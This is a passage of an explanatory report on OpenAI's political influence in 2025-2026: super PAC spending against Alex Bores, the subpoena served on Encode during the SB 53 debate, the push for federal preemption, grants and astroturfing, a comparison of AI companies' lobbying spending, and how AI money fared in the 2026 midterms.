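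Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but it is hard to say how much its money contributed, because Bores's allies outspent it by nearly two to one and Lasher had once worked for the district's retiring congressman. The industry did not gain an ally in Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and by October was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as Hashim and Irwin point out. Bot Mutiny reported that Bores believed the money spent on the race drew more attention to AI as a political issue.

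The Fairshake model depends more on frightening other legislators than on the result in any one race. There is little evidence that it worked here. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 the month after Bores lost, and the RAISE Act remained law.

On the day OpenAI released its paper, Nathan Calvin of Encode said he hoped it would mean an end to "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing", as quoted by Goldman. Brockman plainly contradicted himself by helping run a company that proposed incident reports and audits while funding a campaign against Bores, who wrote a law that requires incident reports. Whether OpenAI also contradicted itself depends on how much say it had in the super PAC, Leading the Future. OpenAI could have publicly objected to the attacks on Bores by name. Lehane told reporters in May that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics", but by then the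 super PAC had been attacking Bores for months.

### SB 53 and federal preemption

In August 2025, while California legislators were debating SB 53, the bill that became the state's frontier AI law, OpenAI served Calvin with a subpoena at his home. The subpoena was part of OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company's restructuring. Calvin accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine the bill and of using the Musk case as a pretext to go after its critics. Goldman reports that OpenAI had implied Musk was secretly funding Encode, which Encode denied.

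Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded publicly that October that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, that it was reasonable to ask who was paying for it, and that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit. His response explains the questions about Musk's money, but not why the subpoena also demanded, according to Calvin, his communications about SB 53, which had no obvious bearing on the restructuring. Joshua Achiam, who later presented the April paper with Altman, publicly criticized the subpoenas at the time and said that doing so was possibly a risk to his career.

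None of this proves that OpenAI set out to weaken support for SB 53, and any such attempt failed, since Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. But a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena whatever the motive, and other groups may have become more reluctant to criticize OpenAI.

A federal law that overrode the states would have spared the industry fights like this one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI rules from the tax bill. Leading the Future and Build American AI then ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law overriding state AI rules. In December President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

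OpenAI wanted preemption throughout, but it offered more in return over time. In March 2025 it proposed a voluntary federal program in exchange for relief from state rules. By June 2026 it was offering compulsory federal testing and rules copied from the strictest states. The change matters a great deal for the paper's safety proposals, because preemption without a federal replacement would have eliminated the only laws that require incident reports and audits, whereas the June plan would extend similar rules to the whole country. Hashim and Irwin think preemption without a replacement has become politically untenable. The state laws still stood in early December.

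### Grants, advertising and local groups

OpenAI also has less direct ways to influence policy, including its Washington workshop and its research grants. The grants total $1 million, about as much as the company spends on lobbying in a quarter. They probably advance the paper's economic ideas more directly than anything else OpenAI does, since each one funds work on a specific proposal. They also give OpenAI friendly relations with people Congress will ask about AI taxes. The recipients' willingness to criticize OpenAI in their 2027 reports will be a fair test of their independence.

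The paid media that journalists have traced came from Leading the Future's network. The reporter Taylor Lorenz uncovered a campaign, linked to the super PAC, that paid influencers to spread anti-China messages. In June OpenAI wrote that groups active on AI policy should "not use tactics like astroturfing", which means disguising a paid campaign as a popular movement. Days later Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

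In late September OpenAI and others backed a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, which plans to work with local politicians on standards for data centers and to prevent bans on building them. According to Yildirim, it will start work in 2027 in states such as Texas, Georgia and Ohio. The group's plans fit the paper's proposals on electricity, and could carry out one of those proposals if the standards make data centers pay for their own power.

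### Spending by other AI companies

OpenAI is a small lobbyist by technology industry standards. Fortune (2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI, employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, but more than half worked for Alphabet and Meta. The table uses Axios' figures for lobbying in the first half of 2026. The figures for gifts come from several sources and cover different periods, so they allow only a rough comparison.

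| Company | Lobbying, January–June 2026 | Company money for political groups | Leaders' gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $2.2 million | None to super PACs, according to OpenAI | Brockmans: $25 million to Leading the Future; Greg Brockman: $25 million to MAGA Inc. |
| Anthropic | $3.5 million | $20 million to Public First Action | Dario Amodei: $1 million to Public First |
| Meta | $13.1 million | "Tens of millions" pledged to its own super PACs | $23 million to Trump-linked causes, including company money |
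| Google | At least $6.5 million | Not known | $23 million to Trump-linked causes, including company money |

Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) gives the figure for Anthropic's donation. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reported Meta's pledge. *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) cites a count by the watchdog Public Citizen, which found that the executives who attended a White House lunch in September, their families and their companies gave $227 million to Trump-linked causes. Elon Musk accounted for $105 million of that.

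OpenAI stands out for its president's personal donations rather than for company spending. Anthropic, by contrast, donated $20 million in its own name to the nonprofit Public First Action. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, though such a restriction still frees other donors' money for campaigns. In the second quarter, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to the super PAC supporting Bores.

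The largest known sum spent on electing a supporter of audits and incident reports came from a network that OpenAI's main rival helps fund. A network that OpenAI's president helped fund spent the most against him. OpenAI's employees were also split between the industry's two sides. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together gave more than $2 million to Public First.

### The results in November

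After the Bores race, Leading the Future mostly avoided close contests. It spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance experts told him the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. More than 100 Democratic campaign workers had signed a letter urging their party to refuse Leading the Future's money. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which is hard to reconcile with the super PAC's original purpose.

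The main exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans in close races who were backed by either side of the AI industry also lost, according to a Fortune count that Stan cites. Because the Republicans backed by Public First did badly too, a national swing to the Democrats explains these defeats better than anger at Leading the Future does. Still, the nickname suggests that the industry's support at least did not help Graham.

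Some headlines overstate how badly AI money did. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes about $170 million of the $250 million to crypto, including the money spent on the most expensive defeat, in Ohio. The AI groups spent $79 million across 68 seats. Their high success rate in safe seats is also poor evidence of what their money achieved, since those candidates would have won anyway.

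Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. After the election, Leading the Future still had just over $20 million, enough to start preparing for 2028.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress. They wrote most of the bills on AI taxes, public ownership and shorter hours, and from January they will decide which bills get hearings and votes. President Trump can veto what they pass. OpenAI will find it harder to stay silent on particular taxes once a committee can call its executives to testify about them.
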